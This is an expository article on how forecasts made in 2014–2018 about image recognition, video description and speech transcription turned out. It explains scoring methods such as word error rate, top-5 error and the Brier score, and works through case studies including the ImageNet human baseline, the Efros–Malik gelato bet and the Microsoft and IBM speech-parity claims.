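# Predictions made in 2014–2018 about machine vision, speech and language, and how they turned out

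## How a forecast about perception or language is scored

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence that recognises what a picture shows or what a speaker has said. Natural-language processing deals with reading, translating and producing text. Both fields improved quickly in the mid-2010s, and between 2014 and 2018 many people predicted when further advances would arrive, including executives, consultancies, individual researchers, and the machine-learning specialists who answered a large survey in 2016. Most of the predicted dates have now passed. Whether a forecast came true often depends on its exact wording and on which humans the computer had to match.

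### The technology in 2014

The optimism had a basis in recent results. Since about 2012, neural networks (programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit examples, instead of following hand-written rules) had sharply cut error rates in fields with plenty of labelled data, such as pictures with their contents named or recordings with transcripts. The standard test for images was the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in naming the object in a photograph. Its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), give the winner's error rate in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, when large neural networks first entered, and 6.7% in 2014. The standard test for speech was Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) reports that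 the older statistical method got 23.6% of the words wrong on this test, and a deep network 17.0%. By May 2015 IBM had reached 8.0%, and *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) put the human figure at around 4%. Traditional systems tended to do badly on noisy recordings, as Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) at the Chinese company Baidu noted in *Deep Speech*.

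Translation and reading were behind. Translation had plenty of data, but neural networks at the time needed inputs and outputs of a fixed length, and sentences vary in length. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) had one network turn the sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second write the translation from that list. After training on 12 million sentence pairs, their system scored 34.8 from English to French on BLEU, a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. That beat a conventional system (33.3) but fell short of the best one (37.0). Reading was even further behind because there were too few examples. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) called it "an elusive challenge" and pointed out that the available sets of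 documents with questions and answers contained only hundreds of items. By comparison, ImageNet contestants had 1.2 million training pictures. Hermann and colleagues created about a million questions by blanking out names in the bullet-point summaries of news stories.

The forecasts examined below were made between 2014 and 2018, concern vision, speech or language, and include either a date or a horizon such as "within five years". Forecasts about self-driving cars are excluded, even though the cars depend on vision, because such a forecast can fail because of steering, law or insurance even when the vision works.

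### Two ways of counting errors

Top-5 error, a measure from ImageNet, is the share of test images for which none of a system's five guesses matches the correct label. Each image has one correct label out of 1,000. Russakovsky and colleagues allowed five guesses because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A photograph of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry", and a system with a single guess would be marked wrong for answering "apple". They also tried scoring only the first guess, and the contestants ranked in the same order.

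Word error rate is the usual measure for speech. The scorer lines up the system's transcript with what the speaker really said and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N for the number of words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the blue file to my sister before noon", and the system writes "please send the new file to sister before noon today". It has substituted "new" for "blue", dropped "my" and added "today". Three errors over ten words make an error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors. Every word counts equally. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, remark that it would be nice to count "Tuesday" for more than "of", but that researchers have found it hard to agree on a replacement. Scorers also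 commonly remove "uh" and "um" and standardize spellings first, so two published rates are comparable only if both teams prepared their transcripts in the same way.

### Task, human, conditions, date

A forecast that computers will match people has four parts: the task, the human they have to match, the conditions, and the date. Forecasters tend to state the date but leave much of the rest unspecified.

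The human baseline is the part of a forecast most easily overlooked. The top-5 error of 5.1% that ImageNet systems had to beat came from one person. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) recounts that a second person, who labelled 258 images, had an error rate of 12%. The better score became "human performance". Two entries in the 2014 contest had error rates of about 8%, worse than the first person's but better than the second's.

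A forecaster in 2014 might have written, "Computers will transcribe speech as well as people by 2020." Nobody can score that without knowing the task, the human benchmark and the test conditions. If the task is transcribing English telephone conversation, the benchmark is the 4% human error rate that IBM quoted as an estimate, and the conditions are those of the Switchboard recordings, then the forecast is wrong. Jurafsky and Martin's list of rough error rates for leading systems from around 2023–4 gives 5.8% for Switchboard. The next step is to change one of these parts at a time.

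- **The human.** Swap in a hurried transcriber who gets one word in ten wrong. The forecast is right with five years to spare, since IBM's 8.0% in 2015 already beats that.
- **The task.** If the task is recognising spoken digits, the forecast was true before anyone made it. If it is transcribing Swahili, the rate in the same list is 51.2%, and no fluent listener misses half the words, so the forecast is wrong whichever human one picks.
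- **The conditions.** Move the microphone to the far side of a dinner party and the listed error rate is 25.5%. It is tempting to set that beside the 4% and call it a rout. But people mishear dinner-party recordings as well, and the 4% belongs to telephone calls. Without a human score on the same recordings the forecast cannot be settled.
- **The date.** Keep the hurried transcriber and replace "by 2020" with "in about ten years". The event came roughly a year after the forecast, so the forecaster had the direction right and the timing badly off.

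Research teams have disagreed about these points. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), from IBM, rejected an earlier claim that a system had matched people on Switchboard. One reason was that many of the same speakers appeared in both the training and the test recordings, which made the system's results look better.

### What kind of fact would make it true

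Forecasts also differ in what they predict: a score, what a laboratory could build, how well a system works outside the laboratory, or how many people use it. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Target | Typical wording | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | "will beat the human score on this test" | Published results on a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule |
| Feasibility | "a leading lab could build it" | A demonstration, or a judgement about what labs could do |
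| Real conditions | "will understand callers on a bad line" | Tests on the speech, images or text that users actually supply |
| Adoption | "most call centres will use it" | Counts of users, sales or jobs |

Forecasts about benchmark scores are the easiest to settle, but it is also easy to read too much into them. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, just under the human error of 5.1%, but cautioned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) raised a similar doubt about questions based on news stories, saying it was unclear how much reading comprehension they required. A benchmark can also be discontinued before a forecast comes due. The ImageNet contest retired its classification track in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%,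 according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Performance in real use can differ greatly from a test score. Yu and colleagues trained a network on spoken search queries recorded in full-bandwidth audio, and it got 27.5% of words wrong on new queries of the same kind. When they removed the upper half of the frequencies from the test recordings, much as a telephone line would, the error rate rose to 53.5%, though the speakers and words were the same. When they instead trained the network on a mixture of both kinds of audio, it got 28.3% of words wrong on the full-bandwidth recordings and 29.3% on the reduced ones. Researchers use the term robustness for how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those of the training and test data, and the network was robust only to conditions that its training data included.

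The 2016 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose to, build a system for it in under a year. Any task that has been done was feasible, but some feasible tasks may have no public result, because a lab may choose not to build the system or not to announce it. Levermore (2023), who scored part of the survey, counted only public achievements and warned that his total was probably too low for that reason.

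Adoption can lag behind capability or run ahead of it. A hospital may have good software and still keep its staff, so scoring Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists takes evidence from the profession as well as test scores. People also willingly use tools that perform worse than a person if the tools are cheap and quick. Jurafsky and Martin say that transcribing any speaker in any environment is far from solved, but that speech recognition is good enough for many practical tasks.

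### The verdicts

Five verdicts cover the outcomes. The due date is the last date on which the event could happen and leave the forecast right.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Right | The event happened by the due date |
| Right but late | The event happened, but after the due date |
| Early | The event happened clearly sooner than the forecaster expected |
| Wrong | The due date has passed and the event has not happened |
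| Cannot be settled | The wording is too loose, or nobody took the measurement that would decide it |

A forecast that something will happen "by 2025" sets only a latest date, so it is right however soon the event comes. The label "early" applies to forecasts that gave an expected time, such as "ten years from now", for something that happened much sooner, such as in three years. "Right but late" is a lenient verdict because almost any optimistic forecast earns it eventually, so the length of the delay matters more than the label.

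### Probabilities and the Brier score

Some forecasters gave a probability as well as a date, and that allows a finer score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to tailor their forecasts to the scoring system instead of stating what they believed. In its usual modern form the score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

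Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5² = 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A person who believes 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Stating 100% raises that to 0.30, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25.

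A score below 0.25 shows skill only if it also beats the score of someone who knows just how often such events happen. Brier's illustration used ten forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 in the modern form (Brier's version counts rain and no-rain separately and comes out twice as large), without any ability to tell a wet day from a dry one. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10.

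Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own forecasts this way in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He got 0.22, which he called better than chance, but barely. His printed sum has twelve terms, including one for a subsidiary forecast that he had said he would not count. Without it the score is 0.21. Most executives gave no probabilities, so a plain verdict on each of their forecasts is fairer than a score. Scoring them would mean reading "will" as 100% and counting a full point against them for each miss, but few people who talk that way mean certainty.

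### Loose words and famous forecasts

Even a carefully worded forecast leaves the scorer something to interpret. In January 2017 Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of the year, which he defined as better-than-human results on most recognised benchmarks, say seven out of ten suggested by experts. A year later he marked the forecast false without having asked the experts. He cited the absence of any such claim from the top labs and the trouble that systems still had with noise, accents and several people talking at once. The verdict may well be correct whether judged by benchmarks or by performance in real conditions, but he based it partly on the latter, which his forecast had not mentioned. Had he marked it true, his score would have gone from 0.21 to 0.19. Levermore likewise concedes that his verdicts on the survey were somewhat subjective.

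The other hazard is in how forecasts are selected for scoring. People repeat a forecast because it was bold or later became embarrassing, and rarely quote an engineer who expected error rates to fall a little further. The distortion can run either way, since companies recounting their own history will keep the forecasts that came true, while sceptics will keep the ones that failed. A tally of well-known forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how reliable forecasters were in general. Brundage, who had trouble finding even his own old predictions, observed that most people make few public forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

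Lists drawn up in advance are better evidence because they keep the dull items. The 2016 survey and Brundage's set both have that advantage. But whoever draws up a list still chooses how hard the forecasts are. Brundage included a 95% forecast that no human-level AI would appear in 2017 and later called it a "freebie". Ten more equally safe forecasts would have improved his score from 0.21 to 0.11.

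## Recognising images and describing video

When Google's network GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.7%, nobody knew whether a person would have done better. People had supplied the labels, but that didn't mean a person would score 100%, because labelling was an easier task. To fill the class "Border terrier", the organisers searched the web for the phrase and paid online workers to say yes or no to each result. A contestant was given only the picture and had to choose from 1,000 classes, and the photographs included more than 120 kinds of dog.

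### Where the 5.1% came from

Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford lab that ran the ImageNet contest, tested how accurately people could label its pictures. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, describes the web page he built for this, which showed a test picture beside the 1,000 class names, each with 13 example photographs. He considered hiring online workers, then undergraduates, and then asked his colleagues to label pictures. He used GoogLeNet's guesses to cut the list to about 100 classes, but people still overlooked the right class and had error rates as high as 13–15%. He then practised on 500 pictures himself and labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute. He got 5.1% of those 1,500 wrong, and GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong on the same pictures.

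Karpathy and GoogLeNet tended to make different kinds of errors. Of his 76 or so errors, 28 came from confusing similar breeds or species, and another 18 from not realising that the right class was on the list. GoogLeNet made about 102 errors, only 7 of which involved similar breeds or species. It missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, 22 times, and it failed on 13 photographs altered with a colour filter and on 6 sketches, toys and other abstract depictions. Karpathy attributed none of his own errors to these three causes.

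Karpathy also predicted in the post that people would soon outperform the best systems only "by use of significant effort, expertise, and time". He thought researchers might fix the trouble with filters fairly easily, and that abstract depictions could take longer. Five months later, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft reported the 4.94% error rate in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, and Karpathy added a note to his post saying he was "astonished to see such rapid progress". The forecast gave no date beyond "soon", so it cannot strictly be settled, but on any ordinary reading it was right. If anything it was too cautious, because the system had slightly outperformed the one person known to have put in the effort.

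The comparison with Karpathy left out a good deal, starting with the uncertainty in his score. It rests on 76 mistakes in 1,500 pictures, which gives a standard error of

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

His long-run error rate could therefore plausibly lie between about 4.0% and 6.2%. Microsoft's score of 4.94% is far more certain because it comes from the full test set of 100,000 pictures, but it is well inside that range, so it would be fair to call the February 2015 result a tie.

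The tie also compared one person with several networks, which Microsoft combined to get its 4.94% error. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* gives 5.71% for its best single network, which is worse than Karpathy's error. People's answers can be combined too. Karpathy and the second labeller both worked through 204 of the pictures, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. GoogLeNet missed 4.9% of the same pictures. The 2.4% overstates how well a real pair would do, because they would have to agree on which of them to believe. In his February note Karpathy wrote that human accuracy is not a single point but depends on how much effort people put in. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach an error of 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. The winning error in 2017 was 2.25%, which falls between those two numbers, so a forecaster who had named a panel of experts as the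 human baseline would have had to wait about two years longer, and the result might still be disputed.

Averages also hid large differences between classes. If each class is scored by the best result any contestant achieved between 2012 and 2014, 121 of the 1,000 classes have perfect scores, while accuracy on the hardest is only 59%. The hard classes include hooks and water bottles, which few people would call difficult.

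Korzekwa estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* that image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the level of a human beginner, and then three years, from 2012 to 2015, to surpass the best human score. Forecasts extrapolated from progress before 2012 would have been far too pessimistic.

### New photographs of the same things

By 2019 researchers had been reporting scores on the same ImageNet pictures for most of a decade, and they might have been unintentionally choosing designs that suited those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs for the same 1,000 classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They then ran existing networks on the new set, ImageNetV2, without retraining them. Accuracy on the first guess was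 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original pictures, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

Accuracy probably fell because the new pictures were a little harder; over-tuning was not the main reason. If it had been, the newest networks should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest time to tune. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and each gain on the old pictures came with a slightly larger gain on the new ones. Recht and colleagues had also asked online workers whether each label fitted its picture. When they built another version from the pictures on which nearly all the workers agreed, the drop disappeared. A small change in how researchers choose photographs can therefore affect accuracy as much as years of research.

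Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people on the 1,000 classes and gave credit for any label that correctly described something in the picture. The five did about equally well on the old and new image sets, whereas every network did worse on the new one. Only the latest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five. Five trained people are a much better human baseline than the single researcher used earlier, and by that baseline networks reached human parity on ImageNet about five years after it was announced.

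ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in 2019, was a harsher test. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The pictures therefore include chairs lying on their backs and hammers on beds. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet, and no training set. Networks that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on the shared classes. The drop may overstate how often such networks would fail in everyday use, since few hammers are on beds. But a person recognises a hammer on a bed without trouble, and the networks had evidently been relying on familiar surroundings, such as a workbench.

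Most of that weakness has since gone, mainly because of a change in training data. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web, without using any of ImageNet's labelled examples. Its first guess was right on 76.2% of ImageNet pictures, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%. On a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, CLIP scored 88.9% and the older network 37.7%. Karpathy had expected abstract depictions like these to be elusive, and it took about seven years for a network to recognise them this well. Meta's Perception Encoder, from April 2025, scores 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on ObjectNet.

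Those last figures need some care, because the training data include billions of web pictures and nobody can be sure how many resemble the test pictures. A system that copes with one kind of change also may not cope with another. Even so, the best systems no longer show the 40-point gap on ObjectNet, and the remaining five-point drop on ImageNetV2 may just reflect its harder pictures. The claim that these networks recognised objects only in familiar settings was right in 2019 but would be wrong about the leading systems of 2025.

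### The gelato bet

ImageNet was also useful as training material for tasks other than image classification. In 2014 the best-known example was R-CNN, a system for object detection, which means finding each object in a picture, drawing a box around it and naming it. R-CNN picks out regions that may contain an object, resizes each one and passes it to a neural network. The usual test was Pascal VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object but few training pictures. R-CNN's developers therefore trained the network on ImageNet's labelled pictures first (pre-training) and then adjusted it on Pascal's (fine-tuning).

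Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, was surprised that this worked, because the two sets of labels were so different. Perhaps the network had benefited only from seeing more pictures, and not from their labels. His colleague Jitendra Malik bet against that. *“The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!” (almost) 10 Years Later* (Efros, 2023) gives the terms, dated 23 September 2014. Malik would buy Efros a gelato with two scoops, one chocolate and one vanilla, if a method existed by "the first day of autumn (Sept 23) of 2015" that could "match or beat the performance of R-CNN on Pascal VOC detection". The method had to do this "without the use of any extra, human annotations", such as ImageNet's labels, in pre-training.

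This bet is much clearer than most forecasts of the time, because it specifies the task, the score to beat, what may not be used and the date. It is limited as a record of opinion, because a person may bet an ice cream on something he thinks fairly unlikely.

The approach Efros had in mind is now called self-supervised learning. As *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) explains, the network is trained on a "pretext task", a puzzle whose answer is already in the data, so nobody has to label anything. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two small squares from a photograph, the second from one of the eight positions around the first, and trained a network to say which position it was. To do this well, a network has to learn something about objects, for instance that a cat's ears are above its eyes.

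The network can also use shortcuts, such as matching lines that run from one square into the next. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of 48 pixels between squares and shifted each one at random. They then found that the network was using colour fringes to work out where in the frame a square had come from. These fringes vary across the picture and appear because camera lenses bend each colour of light slightly differently. The researchers removed some of the colour so that the network couldn't use them. After about four weeks of training, the network chose the right position 38.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and about the same as people.

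Detection scores on Pascal VOC run from 0 to 100%, averaged over 20 kinds of object, and are higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. R-CNN scored 54.2%. Pre-training on the position puzzle gave 46.3%, or 53.0% with a larger network, so the best attempt fell 1.2 points short and Efros lost the bet. The paper's acknowledgements thank Malik "for putting gelato on the line".

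In *“Unsupervised” Self Supervised Deep Learning*, James Hays, who teaches computer vision at Georgia Tech, lists these results alongside some later ones from 2015. He gives the following detection scores, in per cent. "Rescaled" means researchers adjusted the size of the network's initial numbers before fine-tuning.

| Pre-training | Original method | Rescaled | Rescaled, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
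| None | 40.7 | 45.6 | 42.4 |
| Position puzzle, no labels | 46.3 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 54.2 | 56.8 | 68.6 |

The right-hand column matters because the bet did not specify whether the target was R-CNN's published 54.2% or whatever ImageNet labels could achieve with the same network. A method without labels passed the published number soon after the deadline, with 61.7%. But labels were still seven points ahead in the like-for-like comparison, which is closer to what Efros wanted to know. A later method that tracked moving objects through hundreds of thousands of videos narrowed that gap to about four points, 63.2% against 67.3%.

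Four years on, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) mentioned the gelato bet in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* and said that the hope of outdoing labels "remains unfulfilled". They blamed scale, since researchers had been inventing new puzzles but training on only a million or so pictures, even though unlabelled ones were practically free. They trained networks on up to 100 million photographs using two existing puzzles, working out how nine pieces of a picture had been shuffled and restoring the colours of a grey picture. Bigger networks gained more from the extra data and from harder puzzles. On Pascal detection their results matched pre-training with labels, which on a generous reading already wins the bet. Pre-training with labels was still clearly better for naming objects and scenes without full fine-tuning.

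The clearer win came in November 2019 with *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), from a team that included Kaiming He of the 4.94% result and Ross Girshick, who had led the work on R-CNN itself. Its puzzle is to recognise a picture from a fragment. The network turns one random crop of a photograph into a list of numbers, q. A second network does the same for another crop of that photograph, giving k₊, and for crops of many other photographs. Training reduces

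loss = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

Here q·k measures how similar two lists are, the sum runs over k₊ and all the others, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small only when the two crops of the same photograph resemble each other much more than they resemble anything else. "Momentum" refers to the second network, a copy of the first that changes more slowly. This keeps tens of thousands of stored lists comparable as the first network changes.

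With this pre-training, the detector beat the version that used ImageNet labels by up to 0.9 points on the usual Pascal measure, which accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by half. On a stricter measure that requires three-quarters overlap, the lead was up to 4.9 points. According to the paper, no earlier method had caught up with labels on the usual measure, which is hard to reconcile with the match that Goyal and colleagues reported. The two teams trained their detectors differently, so I would not try to date the first match more precisely than 2019.

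*Divide and Contrast* (2021) points out that training on ImageNet's pictures is not completely self-supervised even without the labels, and people did choose those pictures. But momentum contrast also beat training with labels when it learned from a huge collection of Flickr photographs that, according to Doersch and colleagues, had been gathered automatically. Efros himself later argued that deciding how to crop and recolour the pictures is a form of supervision. That may be so, but the bet ruled out only annotations.

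The verdict is right but late, since Efros's one-year forecast took about four years longer than he predicted. Hays calls the bet "just a bit premature", which understates the delay. The terms were precise enough to settle who owed the ice cream in 2015 without argument, and to show four years later that Efros had been right about where the field was going. A vaguer prediction, such as that labels would soon matter less, would have spared him the loss but been of little use to anyone else.

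### Pictures for people who cannot see them

Describing a scene takes much more than naming an object, but researchers were already combining the two in 2014. Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li, for example, joined an image network to a network that produces text and trained the pair to match parts of a picture with parts of a sentence. The system could then write captions for new photographs.

On 30 June 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told users of the site that he looked forward to a computer that could understand a picture and tell a blind person what was in it. This was a more modest prediction than his claim that machines would surpass all the human senses. Trusted Reviews' *Mark Zuckerberg talks telepathy, artificial intelligence and virtual reality* quotes him as saying that such a computer was within reach and "I hope we can deliver it in the next 10 years". Two weeks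 later Business Insider's *One of Mark Zuckerberg's mind-blowing predictions about the future already exists* (2015) said such a system was about to appear.

Later in 2015, Facebook demonstrated software that could answer questions about photographs and tell dog breeds apart, according to Popular Science's *Facebook Says Its Artificial Intelligence Will Be Like A Car*. Facebook released its product for describing photos to blind users on 5 April 2016, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's remark. *Facebook AI Describes Photos to Blind Users* (Crowe, 2016) gives a typical description, that the image "may contain three people, smiling, outdoors". Until then, blind users had heard only the name of the person who posted the picture.

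Whether that counts depends on what "understanding" means. The software recognised separate items and listed them. In Popular Science's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Translate Facebook Photos For The Blind*, one of Facebook's own researchers explains that it could report a cat and a bed, but not that the cat was on the bed or jumping over it. Such relations are often what matters most to a blind person going through a friend's holiday photographs.

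Software that could handle relations reached blind users in 2023, when Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video call, added an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user could photograph the inside of a fridge, ask what was there and then ask what to cook. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), 16,000 blind and partially sighted people tested it, making an average of 25,000 requests a day. The assistant made mistakes, once confidently listing an item that was not on a user's menu. Be My Eyes warned its testers and future users not to rely on it for things like reading prescriptions or crossing the street. Such errors are hard for a blind user to notice, so even occasional ones matter more than they would in a caption for someone who can see the picture.

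Zuckerberg's forecast came true in nine months on a loose reading and in about eight years on a strict one, both before the end of June 2025. He had said "we", which included his own company, and by then Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had put an assistant that describes the wearer's surroundings into its camera glasses. But he had also said "I hope", which committed him to very little.

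### Telling the story of a video

In November 2014 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer at Google and the University of Toronto, answered questions on Reddit. He said that the most exciting areas of the next five years would be the real understanding of videos and text, and that he would be disappointed if by then nothing could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) records the remark. His prediction was due by November 2019. The remark implies that he thought success more likely than not, although disappointment is hard to turn into a probability.

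On a loose reading, Hinton's forecast came true almost at once. *Translating Videos to Natural Language Using Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, posted by Venugopalan, Xu and colleagues in December 2014, describes a system that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short clips, many of them from YouTube. But the system averaged what an image network found in the individual frames, so it would have produced the same sentence for a clip played backwards. A story needs events in order, and Hinton is very unlikely to have meant something only a few weeks away.

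The state of the art at the deadline was better, but it still fell short of the prediction. VideoBERT, which Sun, Myers and colleagues at Google presented in 2019, learned from about 312,000 cooking videos on YouTube by predicting missing pieces of picture and speech. It could then write an instruction for each step of a new cooking video if a person had already marked where the step began and ended. On BLEU, the scale of word overlap used for translation, its captions scored 4.3 out of 100. The score understates their quality, because there are many good ways to describe a clip and the test supplied only one. Even so, VideoBERT captioned cooking steps one at a time, with human help, and could not tell the story of an arbitrary video.

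After 2019, large language models began to accept pictures as input. They could then process a video as a long series of stills mixed with text or sound, and if the whole series fits in a model's input, the model can relate the end to the beginning. In February 2024 Google demonstrated Gemini 1.5 Pro on a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film, sampled at one frame per second. The model could summarise the plot and find particular moments, such as when someone takes a slip of paper from a pocket, and report what was written on it. Hinton's forecast therefore came true a little over four years late, though an earlier demonstration on a shorter video might cut a few months from that.

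Scores on video benchmarks have risen a good deal since. Video-MME, from 2024, has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos that last from 11 seconds to an hour. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 75% of them correctly without subtitles, and Google reported 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. Video-MMMU has questions on what a viewer could have learned from 300 lecture videos. Human experts scored 74.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.6% in November 2025.

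Neither benchmark quite measures what Hinton asked for. A model can sometimes pick the right answer from a single frame or from general knowledge, and one frame per second is too few to follow a card trick. Four-option questions also don't show whether a model would add events that never happened when telling a story, which is the error a listener would most want to know about.

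## Transcribing speech in tests and in noisy rooms

Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, predicted that computers were "likely only a few years away" from human parity in understanding spoken language. His prediction appears in Purdue University's *Dawn or Doom*, in the abstract for a talk scheduled there for September 2015. That December, some researchers in Microsoft's *The quest to create technology that understands speech* made the narrower prediction that computers would recognise words about as well as a person within a few years. Microsoft announced in October 2016 that it had reached that level. The claim was about telephone calls, and it depended on how carefully the human transcribers had listened.

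### Calls to strangers and calls home

NIST, the US standards agency, assembled the test recordings in 2000 from two collections. In the Switchboard half, strangers discuss an assigned topic, such as sport or politics. In the CallHome half, people ring friends and relatives and talk about whatever they like. Each half has 40 main speakers and a little over 21,000 words. CallHome is harder because people who know each other speak more casually, and sometimes two of them share one end of the line. Each end of every call has its own recording, so speech from the two ends does not overlap in the audio.

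*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* gives Switchboard error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. Progress then stalled until neural networks became the standard method. In *Historic achievement*, Microsoft's 2016 announcement, research chief Harry Shum says that even five years earlier he would not have thought the result possible.

The announced error rate was 5.9%, the same as for professional transcribers. A revised version of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) put the system slightly ahead, with error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for the transcribers. The Switchboard difference is about 21 words in 21,400.

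### How hard the transcribers tried

The widely quoted human error rate of 4% on Switchboard rested on a "personal communication" with no supporting data, so Microsoft measured the rate itself. The company already sent recordings to a transcription firm every week, and one week it included the NIST calls without comment. One person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript. They heard the same short, separate snippets as the computer, without the other side of the conversation.

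IBM thought 5.9% looked high and hired a different firm, Appen, for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Appen picked three transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions used in the official transcripts. The transcribers worked independently and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a fourth person checked their work. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

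| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's contractors, routine work | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's first transcriber, before and after checking | 6.1, 5.6 | 8.7, 7.8 |
| IBM's second transcriber | 5.3, 5.1 | 6.9, 6.8 |
| IBM's third transcriber | 5.7, 5.2 | 8.0, 7.6 |
| Microsoft's system, revised paper | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM took the second transcriber's checked scores, 5.1% and 6.8%, as human performance. This slightly favoured people, because IBM chose the best transcriber after seeing the test results. But on CallHome the choice hardly matters, because even the worst of the three transcribers, before checking, did better than either machine. IBM called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

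On CallHome, most of the gap between Microsoft's contractors and IBM's transcribers came from words the contractors left out. They dropped the word "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that IBM's transcribers did better partly because they could hear the whole conversation. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked at Microsoft, acknowledge that IBM made the more thorough attempt to find the limits of human accuracy. They add that people could do better still, for instance if they were allowed to confer. An older study of similar calls found that very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1–4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%.

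They also answered IBM's complaint that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers were in the training data. Microsoft's system made more errors on the four new speakers (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had not trained on any of the speakers. The four were probably just harder to understand, although four speakers are too few to rule out that the system benefited from having trained on the others.

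The machine's errors were also similar to people's. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had made. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), not significantly better than guessing. The machine's one distinctive type of error was mistaking "uh", which a speaker uses to keep talking, for "uh-huh", which a listener uses to encourage the speaker to go on.

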